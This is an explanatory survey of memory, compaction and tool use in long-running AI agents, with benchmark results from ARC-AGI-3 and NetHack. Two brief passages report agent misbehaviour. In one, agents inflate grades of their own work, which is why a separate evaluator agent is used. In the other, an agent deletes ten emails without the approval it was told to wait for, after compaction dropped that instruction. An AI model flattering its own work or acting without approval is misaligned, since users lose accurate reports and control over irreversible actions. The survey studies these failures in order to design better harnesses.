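# Persistent memory and tool access in sustained autonomous work by AI agents

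## How a language model is made to work across many sessions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the job is done or something stops it. People now leave agents to work for hours or days at a time, mostly on software but also on research and business tasks. The model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and keeps nothing of an exchange once it has finished its answer. Continuity comes from the harness, ordinary software around the model that stores text, feeds it back in and carries out the actions the model requests. Some writers call this software a "scaffold".

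An agent's ability to stick with a project for a week depends partly on the model and partly on the harness around it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), asks whether the bottleneck in performance lies in the model, the harness, or the coupling between them. The survey writes an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, and divides H into six parts: an interface for observations, a manager for the model's context, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. The model and harness are not independent, which complicates any experiment that holds one fixed and varies the other. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that those assumptions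 become outdated as models improve.

### One call after another

A single call to a language model is stateless. It does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so a second call can build on the first only if its input includes the text of the first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the whole history with every request. OpenAI also lets developers send a reference to an earlier response instead of the full text, but Codex does not use this option, partly to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. The option would not give the model a memory, because it only moves the stored history from the user's machine to OpenAI's.

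A model's context window limits how long the request can grow. It is the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, including both the input and the answer. The window holds the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of its actions. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the text the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

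A model's context window is plenty for a conversation, but an agent that opens files all day can fill it, and problems start before it is full. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall details less accurately as the window fills, an effect that engineers call context rot. This happens partly because every token can relate to every other, so the model has to handle n² pairs for n tokens. It also happens because short texts are more common than long ones in training data, so models get less practice at connecting things that are far apart. The decline is gradual, and it is smaller in some models than in others.

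The loop is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a user has a small program that reads dates, and one of its tests fails.

1. The harness puts together the first prompt: general instructions, a description of one tool (a shell, the program through which one types commands to a computer), the name of the current folder, and the user's request to fix the test. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that asks the harness to run the tests.
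2. The harness runs them and adds the output to the prompt. One test expected 3 April and got 4 March. The harness sends the whole lot back to the model, which now asks for the file that reads the dates.
3. The contents of the file join the prompt in the same way. The code takes the month before the day, and the model asks for an edit that swaps them.
4. The harness makes the edit and reports that it went through. The model asks for the tests again.
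5. They pass. The model writes an ordinary message to say that it has fixed the bug. The message contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop and hands control back to the user.

The model only wrote text, and the harness ran four of its five outputs as commands on the computer. The model could use the failure from step 2 at step 3 only because the text reporting it was still in the prompt. If the user opens a new session the next morning, the prompt will no longer contain any of this text, although the corrected file will still exist.

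When each call resends everything so far, the total number of tokens sent grows quadratically. If each step adds d tokens, the k-th call sends about kd tokens, and n calls send d·n(n+1)/2 in total. At 2,000 tokens a step, the hundredth prompt is 200,000 tokens long, and the agent has sent just over ten million tokens in all. Bolin acknowledges this growth and describes the remedy, prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier computation for any prompt that begins exactly as a previous one did. Codex therefore avoids changing earlier text. If the working folder changes partway through, the harness appends a message about the change and leaves the original description as it was. Caching saves money and time, but the resent text still takes up the same space in the context window.

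### What survives, and who chooses

The simplest way to carry information forward is to keep the whole transcript. Nothing has to be selected and nothing is lost until the context window is full and the provider refuses the next request. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, gives the example of a research agent that has to read eight documents of about 40,000 tokens each. Those documents alone would overflow the 200,000-token window of earlier models.

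Tool output makes up most of the text in a long run, and a harness can remove it selectively. In Anthropic's version, clearing starts by default at 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each older result with a short placeholder, which preserves the record of the call. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the developer sets the rule and the service applies it before the prompt reaches the model, so the model does not choose what is cleared. This is considered one of the safest methods because the agent can call the tool again. A repeat call can recover a file on disk, but not a web page that has since changed or the output of a process that has ended.

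Many current models write out their thinking before they act, and whether that thinking stays in the transcript depends largely on the provider. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, as it stood in October 2025, said that the service automatically removed earlier thinking. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the service now keeps it by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, among others, and it takes up room like any other text. The provider sends the thinking in encrypted form, and the harness returns it unread with the next request. For certain accounts and models, according to an Anthropic support page, the service rejects a request if the developer has changed anything before a block of thinking, unless the developer agrees to drop the block. An agent without its earlier thinking still has a record of what it did, but may have no record of why it did it or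 what alternatives it considered and never tried.

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a transcript with a summary so the session can continue. The developer sets the transcript length that triggers it (150,000 tokens by default in Anthropic's version) and can rewrite the instructions for the summary, which the model writes. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and continues with those and the five files it used most recently. The summary loses exact wording and the precise order of events, and sometimes a detail that looked trivial but later matters. Anthropic therefore advises developers to start with instructions that capture everything relevant and trim afterwards.

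Codex compacts conversations less transparently. In an early version, the user typed a command and the model wrote a plain-language summary. Now the harness triggers compaction automatically, and OpenAI's server returns a shorter list of items. One item is encrypted and, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Someone who inspects the run afterwards cannot read that item, so they cannot check what it left out.

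A context reset goes further and discards the transcript. The harness starts a fresh session and gives it only a written handoff covering where the work stands and what to do next. The outgoing agent writes the handoff, and its successor can't access anything left out unless it is saved in a file. In a March 2026 article on harness design, Anthropic explains why a reset can be preferable to a summary. Some models start to wrap up their work early as they approach what they treat as the end of their context window. This habit can persist after compaction, but an empty window removes what triggers it. Resets also use extra tokens, add delay and make the harness more complex.

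An agent can also write notes to storage outside the context window and read them back when they might help. Anthropic's memory tool lets a model create, view, edit, rename and delete files, while the developer supplies the storage. A research agent might note in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, then build on that in the next session without rereading the source. In software projects, progress files and Git history serve a similar purpose. The agent chooses what to keep, but it has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, a problem that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) takes as its starting point. Anything the agent doesn't write down is lost to later sessions, and a mistake in its notes is arguably worse, because the agent will later read it as fact.

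One remedy is to have a separate process revise the agent's notes later. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and curates the memories for future sessions. This process, rather than the working agent, then chooses what to keep, and it can take into account how each session ended.

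An automatic log keeps a record of an agent's work without anyone having to choose what to save. In Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, the harness writes each event to a log that it can add to but not rewrite. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also retrieve part of the log, such as the few events before a mistake. Anthropic argues for this design on the grounds that clearing and compaction are irreversible unless the original is stored, and that nobody can tell in advance which tokens a later step will need. That seems right, but the log only helps the model if the relevant part is fetched, and in a log of several million tokens that requires knowing where to look.

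In retrieval from a database, software does that search. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a commercial example. A model reads each conversation, extracts separate items, and sorts them into facts, events, instructions and tasks. When a new fact covers the same topic as an old one, the new one takes precedence, but the service keeps both. It stores most items both as text and as vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that a search can find a passage that shares no words with the query. When the agent asks a question, the service searches in several ways at once, ranks the results, and has a model write an answer from the top ones.

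The working agent doesn't decide what such a database stores or which results it ranks first. Losses are also easy to miss, because when a query returns nothing, the agent has no direct way to tell whether the fact was never stored or the query failed to find it.

### What tools are for

Memory gives an agent information to work from, but the agent interacts with the world only through tools. The harness handles every tool the same way, taking a name and an input and returning text. It matters more whether the agent uses a tool to get information, change something or check its own work.

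To get information, an agent reads files, searches the web or queries a database. A developer can load everything relevant into the context window at the start, or the agent can hold only file paths, links or saved queries and open what it needs. Anthropic reports a shift towards the second approach. It is slower, and an agent without good guidance can waste its window on dead ends. Claude Code combines the two by loading a file of project instructions at the start and searching for the rest.

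Tools that change the world edit files, run programs, send messages or spend money. Developers usually restrict them; Codex, for example, limits which folders the agent may write to from its shell and whether it may use the network. Changes also last after the session ends. The corrected date program is still correct the next morning, and a new agent can read it. An agent with no memory system therefore still has memory if nobody wipes its disk, and researchers who claim to have removed memory in an experiment have to specify what happened to the files.

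The agent was checking its work when it ran the tests a second time. For work with no ready-made tests, the agent may use a browser instead. In the harness that Anthropic described in March 2026, a separate evaluating agent clicks through the finished application as a user would and reports bugs to the agent that built it. The evaluator is separate because agents tend to praise their own work when asked to grade it. Checking matters more over a long project because an unchecked mistake can enter the notes or the handoff, and all later work may then rely on it.

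In the date example, the agent used one shell to get information, act and check its work. This is convenient for the user, but it makes it harder to tell why tools help, because removing the shell takes away all three abilities at once.

### History

*Argus* (Argus Team, 2026) traces most of these ideas to a handful of systems from 2022 and 2023. ReAct (2022) alternated written reasoning with actions in an environment, which is the loop described above. Reflexion (2023) kept feedback from one attempt for use in the next. Generative Agents (2023) simulated a town whose characters stored observations, retrieved them and periodically reflected on them. Voyager (2023) played Minecraft and built a library of skills, stored as programs it could run again. MemGPT (2023) managed several tiers of memory and moved text between the context window and outside storage. Access to files and a shell is now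 standard in coding agents. Codex has a shell tool by default, and Claude Code comes with file search and shell commands.

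## Why long tasks should need stored state and tools: the theoretical case

In theory, long tasks should need stored state and tools because a context window holds a limited amount, small errors add up over many steps, and summaries lose information. Simple arithmetic is enough to state each of these arguments, but real agents don't fully meet the assumptions behind any of them. Coding agents already come with files and a shell, but this doesn't show that long tasks require them.

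### Capacity

Suppose a job requires an agent to work through more tokens of text than its context window can hold. If the session ends when the window fills and nothing carries over, the next session starts from the same point with the same amount of room, so no number of restarts will finish the job. Longer jobs generally use more tokens, so as jobs get longer, they will eventually reach this limit.

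The limit on context length is abrupt. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of facts about drugs and asked it to look some of them up. With 7,000 facts, the prompt filled 97.5% of the model's 200,000-token context window, and the model answered every question correctly. With 8,000, the prompt exceeded the service's limit and the request failed.

Stored state lets an agent work past this ceiling by using extra tokens. If each new session starts by reading a handoff of h tokens, it has W − h tokens left for new work, and the job takes about N/(W − h) sessions. With a 200,000-token window and 20,000-token handoffs, three million tokens of work takes 17 sessions. The agent reads about 320,000 extra tokens of handoffs, which adds 11% to the total.

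The assumption that nothing carries over rarely holds outside an experiment, because files outlast the session. The argument also doesn't settle how much an agent needs to carry over. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *You don't need long context*. In their harness, the model takes one action, updates a short description of the state of the task, and loses the rest of the conversation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol dropped from 84.4% with its full history to 82.4% without it. These tasks are fairly short, though. Even with the full history, the median run peaked at 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT, so the result is weak evidence about a project that lasts a month.

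Belcak and colleagues also appeal to the theory of computation, which shows that a machine can compute anything computable while reading a bounded amount at a time and keeping a finite internal state. Turing's machine could do this because it also had an unlimited tape to write on, so the comparison is as good an argument for needing storage as it is against needing long context windows.

### Compounding error

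If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time completes a 500-step job in about 0.7% of its attempts (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

Now suppose tools let the agent catch and repair a fraction r of its errors. The chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, and the same model completes the job with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 61%.

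Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the success rate falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. They find this encouraging because, once accuracy is high, small gains allow much longer tasks. They state that the calculation assumes every step carries the same independent risk of error and the model never corrects itself.

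An agent can complete more long jobs when its errors cluster in certain jobs than when they are independent. Suppose an agent never errs on half its jobs and gets 98% of steps right on the others. Its average accuracy is 99%, and it completes about half of all 500-step jobs, compared with 0.7% if every step independently had a 99% chance of being right. We can therefore infer very little about long jobs from average accuracy per step unless we also know how the errors cluster.

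The assumption of a constant p can also fail in the other direction, with p falling as the task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and almost every model got the first step right. But when Qwen3-32B, an open model, had to answer without thinking first, its chance of an unbroken run of correct steps fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also declined, which a constant p doesn't allow.

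To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a history of correct answers, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors after seeing its own. This may be because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

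Larger models still showed the effect, but thinking removed it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. The researchers suggest that training with rewards may have made the models aim for the right answer rather than the most likely one. Another possibility they raise is that removing earlier thinking from the history let the models approach each turn afresh. If so, self-conditioning could return in agents that use recent Opus models, because Anthropic's service now keeps those models' earlier thinking by default, as described earlier.

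Self-conditioning complicates the case for memory. Deleting earlier history reduced it in non-thinking models, so a complete transcript can do harm as well as good. The source of the checks also matters, because prompting the models to verify their own answers only partly solved the problem, whereas a failing test provides evidence from outside the model. The illustrative figure of nine repairs in ten is plausible only where such evidence exists.

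### Loss in summaries

If a fact survives each compaction with probability 0.95, it survives twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%. *KVMem* (2026) shows why the summary alone cannot restore what it lost. A lossy summary function C must map some pair of different histories, H₁ and H₂, to the same text, so someone who reads only that text cannot tell which history produced it.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, work out how long the summary has to be. They treat compaction as a one-way message. The sender sees the whole history but not the future question, and the receiver sees only the message and the question. The length of the shortest message that keeps errors below a given rate is the problem's one-way communication complexity, which computer scientists have already bounded for many kinds of question. The analysis covers a single compaction, which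 is the most favourable case because a second one works from the first one's output and can lose more information but not recover any.

Actual summaries can fall well short of this optimum. The researchers put 15,000 items into a conversation and told Anthropic's compaction service that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing set membership that allows occasional false positives, made far fewer errors using the same amount of space.

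Measured losses do not match the assumption of a constant survival rate. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the summary from the first compaction omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. At the initial rate of loss, only about 3% of the rules would have survived ten compactions, but 36% did. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Zahn and Chana instead found that losses sped up after the first compaction. Of 20 project constraints in a simulated conversation, 91% survived one compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. A constant rate would have left 83% after the second and 75%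 after the third.

Whether information survives compaction also depends on its kind. In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that one compaction lost 6% of users' feature requirements, but about 36% of their instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from the finished code what it was building, but the code rarely records what it was told not to do. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The summary omitted that condition, and when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

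A lost fact matters only if the agent needs it later and can't recover it, and the argument is weakest on this point. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens and found no measurable difference in the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on a test of replicating research papers at the lowest threshold, against about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The researchers argue that compaction does little harm on such benchmarks because the goal is fixed and the agent's progress stays on disk.

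A complete log keeps everything but makes information harder to find. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this trade-off as central to memory design. In a simple example from Belcak and colleagues, an agent tosses coins using a tool and may later have to report any one result. If it keeps only a summary of fixed length, it must eventually fail, but with a searchable record it only has to look up the right line.

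Summarising the full log again for every question would avoid building summaries on summaries, but it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes at least 26 minutes. Fox and colleagues instead have the agent search the log with code, which they tested in unfamiliar games. But access to a log does not guarantee a benefit. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the replication test. An agent may not realise that it has forgotten something it should look up.

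### Context rot

Larger windows would solve much of this if models used them well, but the context rot described earlier limits their benefit. (Zahn and Chana use the same term for a separate problem, the gradual loss of stored information through compaction.) According to Agentpedia, a secondary site that reports figures from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos 5's score on GraphWalks, a test of tracing connections through a network described in text, fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at one million. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1. The decline is common at shorter lengths too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, although one model showed no loss.

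These comparisons don't prove that length itself lowers scores. In *CL-bench* (2026), every model did worse with longer material at both high and low reasoning effort, but the longer material also contained more to learn. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways, and scores still dropped sharply.

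Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the main problem in looking things up is competition. A model divides its attention among the tokens in its window, and the share that goes to the relevant evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)),

where s* is the evidence's score for relevance and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. A thousand unrelated tokens with low scores barely change the total, but a few near-copies of the evidence can halve its share. Liu hid a sentence giving a secret code for some noun in up to 32,000 tokens of text. With neutral filler, a small open model remained at least 96% accurate. With sentences of the same form as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the same noun a different code.

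That would explain why Zahn and Chana saw no decline in a nearly full window. Their facts were similar, but each had a unique combination of drug, target and test. An agent's transcript, by contrast, may contain three versions of one file, or test results from before and after a fix, which are rival answers to the same question. If Liu is right, such a transcript should cause more trouble than a novel of the same length. The retrieval experiments used one artificial task and models of at most three billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far this applies to the strongest models.

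Information can stop influencing what an agent does even while it is still in the context window. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this behavioural state decay. They added a second agent that watches the work and issues reminders, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 37.6% to 45.9%. Opus 4.6 gained only 2.4 points. Opus also wrote the reminders, so some of Sonnet's larger gain may have come from a stronger model's help.

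A model can do better by searching a long document for the relevant parts than by reading all of it. Across seven sets of long-document tests, Belcak and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points worse and 40 points better when it searched files through a shell than when it received the whole text. Part of that gain may come from the shell itself, which a model can use to count or match text exactly. Selective reading also saves money by keeping the context window short. For three open models, generating a token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

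### What experiments should find

If these arguments are right, memory should help most when the present situation doesn't reveal what to do. A chessboard shows a player nearly everything that matters for the next move, so a record of earlier moves adds little. In a game with undisclosed rules, the board may look the same before and after the agent learns what a switch does, so the agent needs its history to know what the switch does. Software projects fall in between, because the files show what someone built but rarely what they tried and abandoned.

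Tools should help most where an agent can check its work, and more on long jobs than on short ones. With the figures used earlier, repairing nine errors in ten raises success on a ten-step job from 90% to 99%, and on a 500-step job from under 1% to 61%. If the agent cannot reliably find its mistakes, r is close to zero, and any benefit has to come from what the tools let it read or do.

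## Experiments in unfamiliar games: adding a history and the means to search it

A player who isn't told a game's rules has to investigate them by trying things, noticing what changes, guessing at a rule and testing the guess with the next move. Researchers can count the moves and control what the player remembers, which is hard to do in a laboratory or a software company. By the reasoning of the previous section, stored history should matter a great deal in such games.

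### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but isn't told the goal. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on first sight.

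ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It keeps another 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, meaning they are unpublished but pass through the providers' servers. It reserves a further 55 for a competition.

The score measures how economically an agent plays. If a person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent's score for that level is

S = min((h/a)², 1.15).

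If the person needs 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 0.25. An agent that never completes the level scores zero. The human figure comes from the middle of the ranking of people who completed the level, or just above the middle when their number is even. (The paper's printed formula puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 1.32, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.)

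Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that plays the first three levels of a six-level game at human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can search its records for an hour before a move without losing points. If it forgets what a button does and has to press it again, the extra move lowers its score, and squaring the ratio increases the penalty. The scoring therefore favours agents with good memories, though a person who forgets incurs the same penalty.

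### A complete log, and code to search it

Fox and colleagues built the PRO-LONG harness around the trade-off between detail and searchability. After every action, it adds an entry to a text file with the action's number, the level, the attempt, the score, the agent's short plan, the action itself and the full resulting board. The harness never summarises or deletes anything. On each turn, the agent searches the file as it sees fit and submits up to 20 actions, which the harness carries out before calling the agent again.

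The comparison agent, "no-log", used the same model and tools, including a shell and Python. It had a context window of about 250,000 tokens, and it could save any notes or other files in a folder that persisted. The harness showed it the current board each turn. The experiment therefore measures what a complete, automatic history adds to an agent that can already take notes, which is a harder test than comparing memory with no memory.

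The log helped every model compared this way. On the 25 public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, it raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points. GPT-5.5's average over five runs rose from 24.0% to 41.2%, and Opus 4.6 reached 42.4%. With a limit of 2,000 actions per game, Fable 5 reached 94.6%.

More elaborate harnesses did little better under the same 500-action limit. One, which Fox and colleagues call WorldModeler, uses a prompt of about 600 lines that instructs the agent to write and maintain a simulation of each game. It scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 and used 5.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price, as PRO-LONG, whose prompt is about 30 lines long. Another, Arcgentica, divides the work among four subagents that share a database of findings. It scored 39.0% with Opus 4.6, slightly less than the plain log.

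The researchers started with an agent that could only read files, then added tools one at a time to find out which ones made the log useful.

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log, all of these plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |

An agent with the complete history but no way to search it did about as well as an agent with all the tools and no log. Most of the gain came when Python was added. Adding writing and editing as the last step raised the score by 2.9 points, which is within the run-to-run uncertainty of about 3.5 points on the final score. The researchers didn't test a read-only agent without the log, so the table doesn't show how much the log helped when the agent could only read.

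It also can't separate two uses of Python, searching a long file and calculating. In a game called s5i5, Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the rules as it understood them, replayed every recorded action through it, and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. Where they differed, it revised a rule. Fable 5 was using the log to test its simulator, which it could not have done with a summary of what it believed had happened.

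The researchers then wiped the agent's working folder after every call, destroying its notes and helper programs. GPT-5.5's score barely changed with the log, going from 41.2% to 40.7%, but fell from 24.0% to 19.9% without it. The larger drop fits the agents' tool use, since writing files made up 30% of tool calls without the log and under 5% with it. However, the wiped conditions had only two runs each, and the uncertainty ranges around 24.0% and 19.9% just touch. The wiped agent without the log also kept its context window, so it still had access to its recent history.

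A smaller context window did not measurably lower the scores of agents with the log. When the researchers made Codex compact the conversation at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, GPT-5.5 scored 44.3% with the log, slightly above its usual average, while its score without the log fell. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 showed the same pattern in a much simpler harness. Cutting its window from a million tokens to 100,000 changed its score by at most 0.3 points with the log and lowered it by more than five points without it. Each smaller-window result comes from a single run. With GPT-5.5, the smaller window nearly halved the tokens sent but saved almost no money, because prompt caching became less effective.

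The log supplied extra observations as well as a longer history. After a batch of moves, the no-log agent saw only the final board, whereas the log recorded the board after each move. A tool for retrieving the frames in between raised the no-log agent's score by 3.0 points at the normal window size. Older history evidently mattered too, because a log of only the last 25 actions, enough to cover any one batch, did worse than the full log.

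### Where the history helped, and where it added little

The gain averaged 18 points but varied widely between games. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. GPT-5.5 wrote its own model of the game, extended it as new levels introduced switches, and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. In g50t, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and later levels require several ghosts to hold down switches at the right moments. The log for one run passed 320,000 lines, and GPT-5.5 still averaged 56.3%.

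The log added little in sb26 and cd82. Fox and colleagues explain that the board in those games shows most of what the player needs to know. They were also the shortest games that the agents consistently completed. Sb26 typically took 157 actions with the log and 174 without it, and cd82 took 213 with it and 271 without. The log's small effect in these games matches the theoretical prediction that memory helps when the present situation hides the rules, but there is also less to forget in a shorter game. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the scores, and nobody has yet sorted the games by how much the board reveals and then tested the prediction.

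The game cd82 also shows why agents need more than a log. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines runs without outside tools, Opus 4.7 scored zero on the game. Opus noticed by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it should use both to reproduce a pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a simulation of falling sand. Yet GPT-5.5 plays cd82 well as a coding agent, with or without the log, so something else in the coding set-up must have made the difference, whether Python, better use of the context window or both.

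Luck also made a large difference. Taking the best of five runs for each game raises GPT-5.5's score with the log from 41.2% to 60.1%, a slightly bigger gain than the log itself provides. All of these games are public, and two of the models in the study came out after ARC-AGI-3, so their training data may have included the games. That would inflate the scores both with and without the log, so it matters less for the comparison between them.

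### Learning from earlier deaths in NetHack

Models already know a good deal about NetHack, an old game in which the player descends through a dungeon of more than 50 levels. It is hard because the player has to survive for thousands of moves, and death ends the game for good. Fox and colleagues had each agent play five games in a row, which they call a lifetime, and let the log continue from one game to the next. The score is the proportion of human games that went on to win after reaching a comparable depth and level of character experience.

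The log made only a modest difference in the first game, when agents had no earlier attempt to consult. After five games, GPT-5.6 in Codex had an average best score of 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, over ten lifetimes each. Kimi K3 reached 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it, over fifteen lifetimes each. An agent's best score can rise with more attempts even if it learns nothing, so the increase alone is weak evidence of learning, but the gap between agents with and without the log also widened. Several lifetimes with the log began with scores under 5% and later reached between 20% and 40%, while most of those without it continued to have low scores.

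Each lifetime used the same random seed, the number from which the game generates its dungeon. Some of what the agents carried forward may therefore have been knowledge of one dungeon, such as the location of a staircase, rather than better judgement about NetHack. Such local knowledge is valuable to an agent that works on one project for a month, but it would be less useful to an agent that starts a different project every day.

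### Giving back what a test harness took away

Fox and colleagues added a record to agents that already had plenty of memory. OpenAI studied the opposite case after its GPT-5.6 Sol model did unexpectedly badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the poor result to what ARC Prize's official harness discarded.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had attached to them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so 42 boards at most fit within that limit, and an agent can easily make hundreds of moves in a game.

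OpenAI ran the model through its own API with two changed settings, which kept the reasoning from turn to turn and replaced deletion with compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Neither setting let the model run code, so better memory alone nearly tripled the score. That seems at odds with the tool ladder, in which a full log had no visible effect until the agent could search it. A likely explanation is that the two harnesses preserved different things. The log contained hundreds of raw boards, which an agent has to process before it can learn anything from them. OpenAI's settings kept conclusions the model had already reached directly in its context. The post gives only the combined score, without its variation between runs, so we can't tell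 which setting helped more.

OpenAI's 38.3% is a public-set score, so the right baseline is GPT-5.6 Sol's public-set score in the official harness, which is 13.33% according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Press reports made the gain look larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new result with 7.8%, which suggests an almost fivefold improvement, but that is the model's official score on the semi-private set, which contains different games.

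There is also no reliable way to convert scores between the sets, because ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which is harder. The April paper calls the public games easier, as does ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private set. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize calls the public games harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are consistent with the public games being easier.

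### Why ARC Prize kept its harness bare

ARC Prize had left out memory and tools on purpose. It wants to measure how a system handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, as its human testers did without special training or outside tools. A score can reflect the intelligence of the person who designed the harness, which ARC Prize demonstrated by releasing a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. A bare harness also allows every company's model to be tested under the same conditions, an argument ARC Prize repeated in its reply to OpenAI.

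ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, where Fox and colleagues work, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87. On another game, bp35, it scored zero with and without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that gains from engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. That goes too far, since tr87 was not one of the three games used to build the harnesses, and the gains seem to transfer unevenly. The result does support the paper's other conclusion, that models can read the boards in the format ARC Prize uses.

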